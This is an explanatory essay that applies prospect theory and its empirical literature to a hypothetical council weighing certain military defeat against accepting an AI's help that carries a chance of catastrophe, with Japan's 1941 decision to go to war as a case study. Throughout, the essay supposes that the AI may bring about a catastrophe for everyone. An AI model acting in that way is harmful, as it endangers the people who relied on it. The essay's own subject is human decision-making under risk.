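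The value of a gamble with a single possible loss is the value of the loss multiplied by the weight given to its probability. In Problem 3′, leaving out the 2.25, the sure loss of 3,000 scores 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148. The 80% chance of losing 4,000 scores 0.67 × 4,000^0.88, or about 989. The gamble is less bad, and 92% of people took it. In Problem 4′, the 25% chance of losing 3,000 scores 337 and the 20% chance of losing 4,000 scores 380. The smaller loss is now less bad, and 58% chose it.

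The weights cause most of this reversal. If people used the true probability of 80% in Problem 3′, the gamble would score 1,183, slightly worse than the sure loss, so diminishing sensitivity alone is too weak to make them gamble. They gamble because they weight an 80% chance at about two thirds and a certainty in full.

The estimates are medians from 25 students and don't reproduce every answer from 1979. By these estimates, the two options in Problem 7′ are almost equally bad, but 92% of respondents preferred the 45% chance of losing 6,000.

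### When people gamble and when they pay up

Suppose someone can either take a gamble that loses an amount x with probability p, or pay the gamble's average loss, px. Under the 1992 formulas, they gamble when w(p) is smaller than p^0.88. At p = 80%, w(p) is 0.67 and p^0.88 is 0.82, so they gamble. At p = 5%, w(p) is 0.11 and p^0.88 is 0.07, so they pay. They switch from paying to gambling at about p = 25%.

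The students' own answers fit this closely. They treated a 75% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $63, which means they would rather gamble than pay the average loss of $75. They treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $8, more than the average of $5. At 25%, their figure was $23.50, close to the average of $25.

For gains, the attitudes are the other way round, so there are four cases in all. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern:

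| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 50% or more | 88% of choices cautious | 87% of choices risk-seeking |
| Probability of 10% or less | 78% of choices risk-seeking | 80% of choices cautious |

The pattern explains why some people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. All 25 students were mostly cautious about likely gains and mostly risk-seeking about likely losses, and 22 of them showed the whole pattern.

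Prospect theory therefore doesn't always favour accepting the AI's help. Sure defeat counts in full, while a 50% chance of catastrophe counts as 0.45, which makes the council more willing to accept. But a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as 0.04, four times its stated size, which makes the council less willing. Compared with the expected-value rule, the formulas make a desperate faction, with a stake ratio above about a quarter, more willing to gamble on the AI, and a faction facing a more bearable defeat less willing.

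Tversky and Kahneman's formula fits well only between about 5% and 95%. Near zero, people may either greatly exaggerate a risk or ignore it entirely, and the 1979 paper cites evidence from insurance that they sometimes ignore small chances of disaster. So if the engineer tells the council that the AI is 99.9% safe, the formula can't predict whether they will worry too much about the remaining 0.1% or ignore it.

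### Losses too large to bear

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that each further loss hurts less as losses grow, "unless the larger loss is intolerable". Their example was a loss that would force someone to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood, near which aversion may rise sharply. They thought such exceptions might be fairly common, because large losses often change how people live.

An AI catastrophe that kills everyone may well be an intolerable loss. If the council sees it as one, its value function steepens as the loss approaches catastrophe, and it will be less willing to gamble than the 1992 formulas imply. The council still gives certain defeat extra weight, but its much greater dread of catastrophe may outweigh that effect.

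Experiments with large amounts give mixed evidence that a sure loss makes people gamble. *Your money and your life* (Oliver, 2018) reviewed earlier studies and found weaker support for the reflection effect than the theory's fame suggests. When Laury and Holt used small imaginary sums, people tended to be cautious with gains and to gamble with losses. When the imaginary sums were large, or real money was at stake, the most common pattern was caution with both. In two other analyses, slightly less than half of respondents were cautious with gains and gambled with losses.

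The fourfold pattern also depends on how researchers ask the question. Harbaugh and colleagues found it when people put a price on each gamble. They did not find it when people chose directly between a gamble and its average, and the faction's decision is also a direct choice.

Oliver also ran new tests, asking 60 postgraduates and university staff to imagine inheriting an investment that might lose £100, £10,000 or £1 million, and to name the most they would pay to cancel it. His analysis left out people who named exactly the average in either this question or the matching one about gains. When the chance of losing was 90%, nearly all the rest were risk-seeking at every amount, including 94% at £1 million.

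The caution about unlikely losses was much less robust. At a 10% chance of losing £100, 44% were risk-seeking, so a small majority were cautious, as the theory predicts. At a 10% chance of losing £10,000 or £1 million, 58% were risk-seeking. The groups had only 26 to 39 people, and payments depended on the answers but came to at most £1 a question. Some respondents may also have found it hard to imagine paying £100,000 to cancel a possible loss. Still, the result goes against the idea that people become more careful as a possible loss grows.

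Results from life-and-death questions depended on the format. Oliver asked people to imagine that they would normally live another 36 months but now faced a 90% chance of losing all of them, and asked how many months they would give up for certain to avoid that gamble. In valuation questions like this, with as much as 40 years of life at stake, the fourfold pattern was strong. When people chose directly between two treatments, the pattern mostly faded and remained significant only for short extensions of life. Earlier work by Attema and colleagues, using mid-range probabilities, found people cautious about both gains and losses of life years.

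People do seem to exaggerate small probabilities even when the payments are large, at least for gains. In an experiment at Beijing University that Tversky and Kahneman described, students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. They still priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times what it would pay on average, roughly as the students in California had.

There is stronger evidence that people tend to gamble when a loss is likely than that they are cautious when it is unlikely. Both tendencies have appeared in large samples with imaginary money. Ikeda, Yamamura and Tsutsui (2020), in *COVID-19 Enhanced Diminishing Sensitivity in Prospect-Theory Risk Preferences*, surveyed about 3,500 to 4,400 people in Japan in each of five waves from March to June 2020. They asked for the most people would pay to insure against a 50% chance of losing 100,000 yen, and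 against a 0.1% chance of losing 5 million yen. In every wave, the average premium was below the expected loss for the likely risk and above it for the unlikely one.

Both premiums fell as the pandemic spread, so people became more tolerant of risk in both questions. The estimated value and weighting functions changed most sharply in April, just after the government declared a state of emergency. A pandemic differs from a war, and many other things changed that spring, but the result suggests that people under threat may become more willing to gamble with losses within a few weeks.

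### Politicians and professionals

The people deciding for the faction would be leaders rather than students, but experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Prospect Theory* cites an analysis of thirty business decision makers, only three of whom were cautious about both gains and losses. *Do financial professionals behave according to prospect theory?* (2013) reports clear support for the theory among private bankers and fund managers, though Oliver's review describes the reflection in that study (the switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses) as mild.

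Several experiments have compared politicians with other people. Linde and Vis found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than others did. *How politicians make decisions under risk* similarly reports that politicians were less inclined than students to gamble on losses.

*In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, by Vis and Stolwijk, reports a larger difference in an experiment with local politicians from 27 larger Dutch municipalities and students at three universities. Turning gains into losses raised the share choosing the gamble by 17 percentage points among the politicians and 33 among the students. The groups' answers to other problems did not suggest that politicians reason better in general, and on some problems the politicians did worse.

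Vis and Stolwijk also summarised a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared experiments on elites with the same experiments on the public. The two groups mostly responded alike. Where their attitudes differed, it was mainly because elites were older, better educated and more often male.

Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave members of parliament a version of Tversky and Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem, in which an outbreak will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In the loss wording, 400 people will die under one programme. The other programme has a 33% probability that nobody will die and a 66% probability that all 600 will. The gain wording describes the same programmes by the number of people saved, so the first saves 200.

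Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. The paper's appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, estimates that 41% of politicians chose the risky programme with the gain wording and 80% with the loss wording. Among citizens, the share rose from 36% to 71%. The politicians were at least as susceptible to the wording as the citizens, and somewhat more willing to take the risk in both versions. A variant meant to make the politicians feel more accountable for the decision had no clear effect.

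The result was weaker in Israel, where 53% of the politicians took the risk with the gain wording and 69% with the loss wording. Only 29 Israeli members took part, too few to show whether that increase was real. Sheffer and Loewen found in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* that the wording also affected choices among 440 local politicians in the United States, who were given a modified version of the problem.

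The disease problem resembles the faction's choice more closely than the money gambles do. Refusing the gamble means 400 deaths for certain, and taking it means a 66% chance of 600 deaths, so the stake ratio is two thirds and the probability is almost exactly at the expected-value threshold. Four in five politicians chose the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with two in five when they read about lives saved. But the worst outcome was 600 deaths in a country that would otherwise carry on as before, and few of the politicians would have regarded that as intolerable in Kahneman and Tversky's sense.

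## The faction's choice worked through in numbers

Certainty makes defeat look worse to the council, and the extra weight people give to small risks makes the AI look more dangerous. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas can be used to estimate which effect is larger. The resulting thresholds predict what a council would do if it chose like the students in their study, not what it ought to do.

### The rule when every outcome is a loss

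Suppose the council compares both options with the country as it was before the war. Refusing the AI's help is then a sure loss of D, and accepting it is a gamble that loses C with probability q. A sure loss has a decision weight of 1, so the two options score:

Refuse: −2.25 × D^0.88

Accept: −2.25 × w(q) × C^0.88

The council accepts if the second score is less negative than the first. Dividing both by −2.25 × C^0.88 gives:

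accept if w(q) < (D/C)^0.88

The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 cancels out. The rule differs from the expected-value rule, q < D/C, in that the decision weight of q replaces q and the stake ratio is raised to the power 0.88.

With D = 50 and C = 100, the right-hand side is 0.5^0.88, or 0.543. No simple formula turns a decision weight back into a probability, so the threshold must be found by trying values of q. A 60% chance has a weight of 0.518 and a 64% chance has a weight of 0.545, so the threshold is just under 64%. Tversky and Kahneman give the same figure for money: a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200.

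Both parts of the theory raise the threshold here. Diminishing sensitivity alone, with unweighted probabilities, would raise it from 50% to 54%, and the decision weights alone would raise it to 57%.

Williams's subjects gambled more than this, accepting an 80% chance of the larger loss at the same stake ratio. The formulas do predict the gamble that most politicians took in the disease problem when its outcomes were described as deaths. The stake ratio there is two thirds, so the threshold is 83%, well above the 66% chance of the worse outcome.

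The rule uses only the ratio of D to C, so the threshold is the same for losing a province as for losing a continent if the catastrophe grows in proportion. The students' answers about losses scaled roughly with the amounts, but the largest loss in the experiment was $400. Applying the formulas to a war assumes that the same proportions hold for losses thousands of times larger.

### How the threshold changes with the stake ratio

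| Stake ratio (D/C) | Threshold by expected value | Threshold by the 1992 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.6% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.3% |

The two rules allow the same risk at a stake ratio of about 0.245. Above that ratio, the council accepts more risk than the expected-value rule allows, and the gap is widest, at about 17 percentage points, when defeat is roughly two thirds as bad as catastrophe. Below it, the council rejects some risks that the expected-value rule would accept.

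At low stake ratios, the two parts of the theory move the threshold in opposite directions. When defeat is a tenth as bad as catastrophe, diminishing sensitivity alone would raise the threshold from 10% to 13%, and the decision weights alone would lower it to about 4%. The weights have the larger effect, so the two together put the threshold at 6.6%.

So on these estimates the theory predicts recklessness only in a council that considers the loss from defeat a large fraction of the loss from catastrophe. A council that regards extinction as ten times worse than occupation would refuse an 8% risk that it would accept under the expected-value rule. Even then, the theory changes the decision only when q lies between the two thresholds. At this stake ratio of one tenth, the council would accept the AI's help if q were 5% and refuse it if q were 15%, under both the theory and expected value.

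The 0.3% in the last row is an extrapolation, well below the range where the weighting formula fits. The students' answers about small risks were uneven. They treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3 (the formulas give about $5), and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14 (the formulas give about $10).

The table also assumes that a loyal AI always saves the faction. If a loyal AI succeeds only 80% of the time, accepting its help carries a risk of ordinary defeat as well as catastrophe. The 1992 version of the theory gives catastrophe the weight w(q) and gives defeat the weight of the total chance of loss, minus w(q). At a stake ratio of 0.5, the theory's threshold falls from 64% to 59%, about as much as the expected-value threshold, which falls from 50% to 44%.

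### The same war, stated differently

Suppose the stake ratio stays at 0.5, but the general describes the enemy's threat differently or the council judges it from a different starting point.

| How the council sees the choice | Threshold by expected value | Threshold by the 1992 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat is certain without the AI | 50% | 64% |
| Defeat is 99% likely | 49.5% | 59% |
| Defeat is 85% likely | 42.5% | 40% |
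| War has a one-in-four chance, and both dangers arise only if it comes | 50% | 36% |
| Defeat is the starting point, so survival is a gain | 50% | 21% |
| Catastrophe is the starting point, so defeat and survival are both gains | 50% | 29% |

**Defeat is likely but not certain.** In the second and third rows, the council learns that it has some chance of avoiding defeat without the AI, so the threshold should fall a little under expected value. It falls much further under the formulas, because they reduce the weight of defeat by more than its probability drops. When defeat goes from certain to 85% likely, its probability falls by 15% but its weight falls by 28%. Even if a general just says "99%" instead of "certainly", the threshold falls by more than four points, compared with half a point under expected value.

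At 90%, both rules give a threshold of about 45%. At 85%, the council is slightly more cautious than it would be under the expected-value rule. A modest doubt about the general's forecast removes the extra willingness to gamble that certain defeat produced.

**War may not come.** In the fourth row the faction would call on the AI only if war broke out, so refusing carries a 25% chance of defeat and accepting carries a 25% × q chance of catastrophe. Expected value gives the same answer as before, as the independence axiom requires. But the weights don't shrink in proportion to the probabilities. Replacing certain defeat with a 50% chance of catastrophe cuts the weight by 55%, from 1 to 0.45, while replacing a 25% chance of defeat with a 12.5% chance of catastrophe cuts it by only a third, from 0.29 to 0.19. Accepting the AI therefore seems to reduce the danger less, which makes the council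 harder to persuade.

As war becomes less likely, the threshold falls fastest near certainty and levels off once the chance of war is about 50%. The threshold is 60% when war has a 99% chance, 50% when it has a 90% chance, and 37% when it has either a 50% or a 10% chance. A council that accepts the AI at q = 60% when defeat is sure, but refuses it when both dangers are halved, behaves as the formulas predict. The formulas don't reproduce the finding of Blavatskyy and colleagues that sharper cuts in probability produce more reversals. They also assume that the council combines the chance of war with what happens afterwards, which people often fail to do.

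**Defeat is the starting point.** A council that has already come to terms with losing sees refusal as no change. With D = 50 and C = 100, accepting the AI offers a gain of 50 with probability 1 − q and a further loss of 50 with probability q. The council accepts if:

w⁺(1 − q) × 50^0.88 > 2.25 × w(q) × 50^0.88

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains. At q = 21%, the left-hand weight and 2.25 times the right-hand weight are both 0.60. Loss aversion no longer cancels out, and it causes more than half of the threshold's fall from 64% to 21%. Without it, the threshold would be 47%. With a stake ratio of 0.1, this starting point lowers the threshold from 6.6% to 1.7%.

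**If the council takes catastrophe as its starting point**, everything short of extinction counts as a gain. It can have 50 for certain by refusing or 100 with probability 1 − q by accepting. The weights now favour the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman found that a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of $200, which puts the faction's threshold for q at 29%.

### Which starting point a council would use

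The threshold is three times as high when the council's reference point is the pre-war country as when it is defeat, and prospect theory doesn't specify which one the council will use. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) tested six possible rules for how people choose a reference point. The participants were 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. Each made 70 choices between gambles, and a third of them played one choice for real, winning on average more than half a week's salary.

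The two most common rules were the status quo and the best outcome a person could be sure of getting, each used by about 30% of people. For the faction, the status quo would usually mean the country as it was, with a threshold of 64%. Refusing means certain defeat and accepting could bring catastrophe, so defeat is the best outcome the faction can be sure of, which gives a threshold of 21%.

About another 10% of people compared the best outcome of each option and used the lower of the two as their reference point. For the faction this is also defeat, but these people were optimists who gave gains twice the weight of losses. Changing the weight on losses in the formula from 2.25 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 21% to about 73%. Two councils that have both accepted defeat could therefore react to the AI's offer in opposite ways, because one gives more weight to what it might still lose and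 the other to what it might win back.

The participants in Moldova never faced a real loss, because every gamble paid something. No one knows how the proportions would change for a country at war. Still, the study makes it doubtful that the pre-war country is the obvious starting point.

How an adviser asks the question may also set the starting point. Baillon and colleagues cite work by Hershey and Schoemaker, who asked people what probability would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome. People treated the sure outcome as their starting point and saw the gamble as a chance to gain or lose from there. Medical researchers who asked people to think aloud while choosing found that they reasoned similarly about years of life.

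This is a problem if an adviser tries to measure the stake ratio by asking leaders at what q they would find the two options equally good, because the question itself could make defeat the starting point. Leaders who think defeat is half as bad as catastrophe might then answer 21%, and the adviser, taking that at face value, would conclude that they think defeat is only about a fifth as bad.

### Testing the formulas against later estimates

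The 1992 figures come from 25 students. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of the same functions from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average exponent for losses was 0.71, compared with 0.88 in 1992, so diminishing sensitivity was stronger. With the lower exponent, losing 100 feels 1.64 times as bad as losing 50, instead of 1.84 times.

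Imai and colleagues mostly described the weights with a different formula, which has one number for how strongly people respond to changes in probability and another for the overall height of the curve. With their averages it is:

w(p) = 0.98 × p^0.68 / (0.98 × p^0.68 + (1 − p)^0.68)

These averages give thresholds of 67%, 11% and 0.9% at stake ratios of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The first is close to the 1992 result. But at a ratio of 0.1, the council now accepts slightly more risk than the expected-value rule allows, whereas under the 1992 estimates it accepted less. The point where the two rules cross moves from about 25% to about 4%. The claim that the theory predicts recklessness only when defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe therefore depends on the 1992 estimates.

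The effect of restating the enemy risk holds up better. With the averages, the threshold at a stake ratio of 0.5 falls from 67% to 46% when defeat is 85% likely, and to 45% when war has a one-in-four chance. Both falls are much larger than expected value implies. The 46% is a little above the expected-value threshold of 42.5%, but with the 1992 formulas it was a little below, so the theory doesn't settle whether the council would be too bold or too cautious at that point.

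When defeat is the starting point, the threshold also depends on loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, put the average at 1.955, based on 607 estimates, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 1.82 and 2.10. Using 1.955 in the 1992 formulas raises the threshold from 21% to 25%, while 1.82 gives 27% and 2.10 gives 23%. Combining 1.955 with the average weights, and assuming the same curvature for gains and losses, gives 27%, which is still less than half the threshold for a council that starts from the pre-war country.

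The estimates behind these averages vary a lot. In the middle half of the studies, the exponent ranged from 0.49 to 0.92 for gains and losses together, and the response to probability from 0.55 to 0.83. At a stake ratio of 0.5, combining the extremes of these ranges in every way gives thresholds between 54% and 84%, all above 50%. At a stake ratio of 0.1, the thresholds run from 3% to 30%, so the council could be either too cautious or too bold.

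In all four combinations, restating the enemy risk lowers the threshold at a stake ratio of 0.5. Saying that defeat is 85% likely lowers it by 12 to 31 points, compared with 7.5 under expected value. Setting the chance of war at one in four lowers it by 9 to 36 points, while under expected value it would not change. In about 8% of the estimates, however, people responded too strongly to probability instead of too weakly, and a one-in-four chance of war then raises the threshold. Imai and colleagues attribute these overly strong responses largely to imprecise measurement.

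The way researchers asked the question predicted the results better than any other recorded feature of the studies. Lists of sure amounts like those Tversky and Kahneman used produced exponents closer to 1 and a weaker response to probability than direct choices between two gambles, and the faction faces a direct choice. If the difference is real, the 1992 formulas make a council with a low stake ratio look more cautious than it would be. But other features of the studies may account for the difference, and Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in people's response to probability. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their paper, calls the variation between studies "vast".

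Choices about money may also be a poor guide to choices about deaths. In *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, researchers asked people to choose between rescue plans for imaginary fires, air crashes and shipping accidents. People tended to choose the risky plans, but for most participants each further death mattered more than the one before, the opposite of diminishing sensitivity. Even for money, about a quarter of the loss estimates Imai and colleagues collected showed no diminishing sensitivity or the reverse.

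Raising the exponent to 1.1 gives an idea of how this would affect the faction's choice. At a stake ratio of 0.5, the threshold is 52% with the 1992 weights and 46% with the average ones, so the council's extra willingness to gamble has mostly disappeared. The two rules now cross at a ratio of about 0.47 with the 1992 weights. But with the average weights, the threshold still falls from 46% to 30% if defeat is 85% likely rather than certain, and to 29% if war has a one-in-four chance. Certain defeat still makes the council much more willing to accept the AI, even when the council is no longer more willing than the expected-value rule recommends.

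## When defeat only appears certain

People can give a defeat the extra weight they give to certain outcomes when it only looks certain. A forecast of defeat can look certain because the forecaster has left out the conditions it depends on. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, named this the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if some earlier event happens.

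### A game in two stages

The effect first appeared in 1979, in a variant of the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. In this variant, Problem 10, players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing after the first stage. Those who reached the second stage got either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose between these before the game began.

Counting both stages, Problem 10 offers a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. Problem 4 offers the same chances in a single stage, and only 35% of people chose the 3,000 there. Kahneman and Tversky found that 78% of 141 people chose it in Problem 10, almost the same share as when the 3,000 was certain from the start.

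People seem to have ignored the first stage because it was the same whichever option they picked. The independence axiom permits that, but they would probably have answered differently if the problem had given the probabilities of the two stages multiplied together. Tversky and Kahneman considered this inconsistency more serious than the ordinary certainty effect, because a preference should not depend on how the options are described.

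They repeated the test in 1981 with three groups of about 80 students, and one student in ten played for real money.

| Version | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| Two stages, with a 75% chance of going out in the first | $30 for certain in the second stage | 80% chance of $45 in the second stage | 74% |
| The same odds in one stage | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

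The effect also appeared when the losses were deaths. Most people thought a sure loss of 75 lives in an epidemic was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. When the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 and an 8% chance of losing 100, most preferred the 10% chance of losing 75. Tversky and Kahneman then told people that the disease was dangerous only if a particular virus carried it, which had a probability of 10%. If it did, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10% and 8%, but people chose as they had when the 75 deaths were certain.

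"If war comes, we lose" has the same form as the virus problem. The council hears that defeat is certain and ignores the "if". By the earlier calculation, a one-in-four chance of war should lower the threshold from 64% to 36% for a council that combines the probabilities and follows the 1992 formulas. A council that ignores the first stage, as most players did, stays at 64%. If q is 50%, the council will accept or refuse the AI depending on how the general puts it.

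### Accepting the AI before war comes

Under the expected-value rule, ignoring the first stage does no harm in these examples, because the threshold is 50% either way. This holds only if nothing bad can happen unless war comes. But the AI may need months of access to the faction's factories and networks before it can be useful in a war, in which case the faction would have to accept its help during peacetime.

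Refusing now carries a 25% chance of losing D, but accepting carries the full risk q of losing C, whether or not the enemy attacks. With D = 50 and C = 100, the expected loss from refusing is 12.5, so accepting has the lower expected loss only if q is below 12.5%. The 1992 formulas put this threshold at about 9%. A council that reasons as if war had already begun would still use a threshold of 50% or 64%. At q = 30%, it would accept the AI's help, taking on an expected loss of 30 to avoid one of 12.5.

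The experiments don't prove that people would make this mistake, because in all of them the early ending was the same for both options, and Tversky and Kahneman expected people to ignore a stage only in that case. But a council that hears only about what will happen if war comes could easily miss a difference between the early endings.

### What "we will lose" leaves out

The chance of war is only one of the conditions. Suppose the general's forecast holds only if all of these are true:

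- The enemy attacks, which has a 60% chance.
- It refuses any terms the faction could live with, which has a 70% chance if it attacks.
- No ally joins the faction and no delay saves it, which has an 80% chance if there are no terms.

The chance of defeat is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, even though each condition is likely on its own. If the faction must accept the AI now, the expected-value threshold is about 17% instead of 50%. A settlement would also involve some loss, which raises the threshold a little.

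Britain's position in 1940 shows that defeat can look certain when it is not. After the evacuation from Dunkirk, Britain had no means of challenging Germany's control of Europe and no remaining allies on the continent. Some of Churchill's cabinet, including Lord Halifax, wanted to explore a settlement. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, wrote that Britain's only hope was for the Soviet Union and the United States to enter the war, which depended on German and Japanese blunders. Both blunders came within eighteen months, so a general who had called defeat certain in June 1940 would have been wrong. Record attributed this to sheer luck, however, so the case gives little reason to expect rescue.

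The AI's offer can also look more certain than it is. Tversky and Kahneman described a study in which Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people about an imaginary vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it better when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. An AI that promises to remove the human enemy offers full protection against one danger. The council may value that more than an equal reduction in its overall chance of ruin, particularly if it has other enemies.

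### Rounding up to certainty

Even if a general mentions the remaining doubt, listeners may disregard it. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people simplify prospects before they evaluate them. They may treat a 49% chance of winning 101 as an even chance of winning 100, and they may ignore very unlikely outcomes altogether. People told that defeat is 95% likely may therefore treat it as certain.

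Under the 1992 formulas, with D = 50 and C = 100, the council's threshold is 51% if it takes the 95% at face value and 64% if it rounds it up to 100%. The same rounding moves the expected-value rule's threshold only from 47.5% to 50%.

Because of the certainty effect, people who notice a remaining 5% chance of avoiding defeat will give it a lot of weight, but people who round a 95% chance of defeat up to certainty will give it none. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky argued that the weights on very small probabilities are unstable for this reason, so two members of the council could reach very different judgments from the same briefing.

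Kahneman and Tversky wrote that a physician, and perhaps a president's adviser, could sway a decision through framing, without hiding or distorting anything. Advisers can also do this by accident. Generals, for example, speak of losing "if war comes" because planning for war is their job.

### Japan in 1941

The leaders who took Japan into war with the United States left records of how they described a similar choice. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When it occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice stopped oil sales. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, at least three quarters of that from the United States, and by Record's account its stocks would last 18 to 24 months in normal use. The Americans would not restore trade until Japan withdrew from China and Indochina.

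Japan's leaders said that without war the country would face a steady and certain decline. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the National Planning Board, told a meeting before the Emperor in September that national power was falling day by day and that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. Two months later the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said ships would stop moving in two years and Japan would become "a third-class nation after 2 or 3 years" if it did nothing.

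They were much less sure about war. A paper prepared for the September meeting predicted a long one and said it was almost impossible to expect the United States to surrender. Japan's hope, according to the paper, was that American public opinion would change, perhaps after Japanese victories in Southeast Asia or the surrender of Britain. In 1940, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could run wild for half a year or perhaps a year, but had no confidence after that.

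The Emperor had doubts too. In *Realism versus Liberalism*, Saito (2014) quotes a naval diary on a late July meeting where the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, argued for war. When asked, Nagano admitted that he could not count on winning a long war, although he had promised victory in his own paper. The Emperor apparently wondered about starting a war with no prospect of success.

At a meeting of senior statesmen at the end of November, Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, a former prime minister, warned the government not to bring on sudden ruin by trying to avoid gradual ruin. He accepted that Japan was declining and compared the sizes of the two losses, as the expected-value rule requires, but his warning did not change the decision.

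### The conditions on Japan's decline

Suzuki's fuel forecast was reasonable, but it assumed that the embargo would continue, which depended on Washington's terms and on whether Japan would meet them. The September paper dismissed the possibility of a deal in advance, calling war with the United States historically inevitable and saying that any concession would bring further demands until Japan lay prostrate.

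Late in 1941 Japan's ambassador in Washington, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed a smaller deal that would restore the position before July, with Japan out of southern Indochina and American trade resumed. The heads of the US Army and Navy favoured it because they wanted time to strengthen their defences. Record notes that the US government was unwilling to make even a temporary concession, so the Japanese leaders who expected nothing from talks were at least partly right.

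Japan's leaders also assumed that attacking British and Dutch colonies would bring the United States into the war even if Japan did not attack American territory. Roosevelt was less sure. He worried that in that case he would have to persuade Congress to fight for European colonies. In August the House of Representatives had extended the military draft by a single vote. A few days before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt promised the British ambassador that the United States would fight, but nobody knows whether Congress would have agreed.

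Japan's leaders were therefore comparing a decline that was certain only under several conditions with a war whose dangers they knew about. The parallel with the two-stage game is loose, because the conditions were mostly choices by the two governments, with no known odds, and Japan could influence some of them. But the leaders ignored the conditions much as people do in the game.

### Three studies of the decision

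Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, tested prospect theory on the transcripts of the leaders' discussions. They coded the statements for the speakers' reference points and the riskiness of the policies they recommended, and found that the two were systematically related. The group's reference point made all the options look like losses, and Levi and Whyte concluded that the leaders went to war to avoid losses they saw as certain.

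The statements came from conferences between July and December 1941. According to Levi and Whyte, the hardliners and the moderates differed only in degree by then, and the moderates had given way by the end of November. Levi and Whyte inferred that the reference point was the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, the empire that Japan was trying to build, so any compromise with the United States was a loss.

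The link between words and recommendations doesn't show which came first, because a minister who already wanted war had good reason to describe peace as a loss. The transcripts still suggest that leaders found this description persuasive, or at least expected their colleagues to.

In a 2018 book about the Japanese army's economists, Kuniaki Makino studied what the army knew about the odds. The army created its research unit after Soviet forces defeated Japan at Nomonhan in 1939. In *The Conclusions of the Army Akimaru Unit's Economic Research*, Makino describes the unit's task as finding the weakest points in the economies of likely enemies and working out how long Japan's own could last. Its organiser, Jiro Akimaru, recruited economists of opposing schools, including Hiromi Arisawa, a Marxist whom the authorities had arrested in 1938.

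Makino concluded that ignorance did not cause the war, since the gap in economic strength was common knowledge among officials. Makino used prospect theory to explain why they fought anyway. Without war, Japan would almost certainly decline over two or three years until it had to submit. War would very probably end in disastrous defeat, but there was a small chance that Germany would beat the Soviet Union and Britain and that the Americans would then make peace.

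On this account, better information about Japan's weakness didn't necessarily discourage war, because the figures that showed how badly a long war would go also showed how fast Japan would decline without one. An adviser to the faction's council has the same difficulty, since a detailed account of the enemy's strength may mostly make the sure loss more vivid.

In the most recent study, *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, Kobayashi (2025) argued that Levi and Whyte had treated the conference as a single decision-maker, although its members represented rival institutions. Their transcripts also began so late that pressure to agree within the group could explain the result just as well as prospect theory. Kobayashi instead treated the army as the body that in effect made the decision, and studied how its values had formed over the decades before 1941.

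In this account, the army wanted resources and security from Manchuria, a region of northern China that it seized in 1931. When Manchuria provided too little of either, the army pushed further into China. Each disappointment led to a larger commitment, and by 1941 withdrawal meant admitting that the whole effort had been wasted. Tojo told the Emperor's conference in November that Japan had sent a million men, suffered more than a hundred thousand dead and spent tens of billions of yen, and had to gain something from it. Kobayashi added a second motive, Japan's resentment of an international order in which it felt that Britain and the United States denied it the rank it deserved.

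Withdrawal from China was a clear loss compared with the army's position when the final American terms arrived on 26 November. Kobayashi therefore called war with the United States "an inevitable decision" in his English summary for the journal's *Abstracts* (2025).

"Inevitable" is too strong, because prospect theory describes tendencies. Even in the problem where a sure loss pushed people hardest towards gambling, 8% took the sure loss. Kobayashi's evidence also includes leaders who changed course. In 1938 the Japanese army's general staff planned to cut its forces in China after 1940 if the war was still on, but dropped the plan when commanders there objected.

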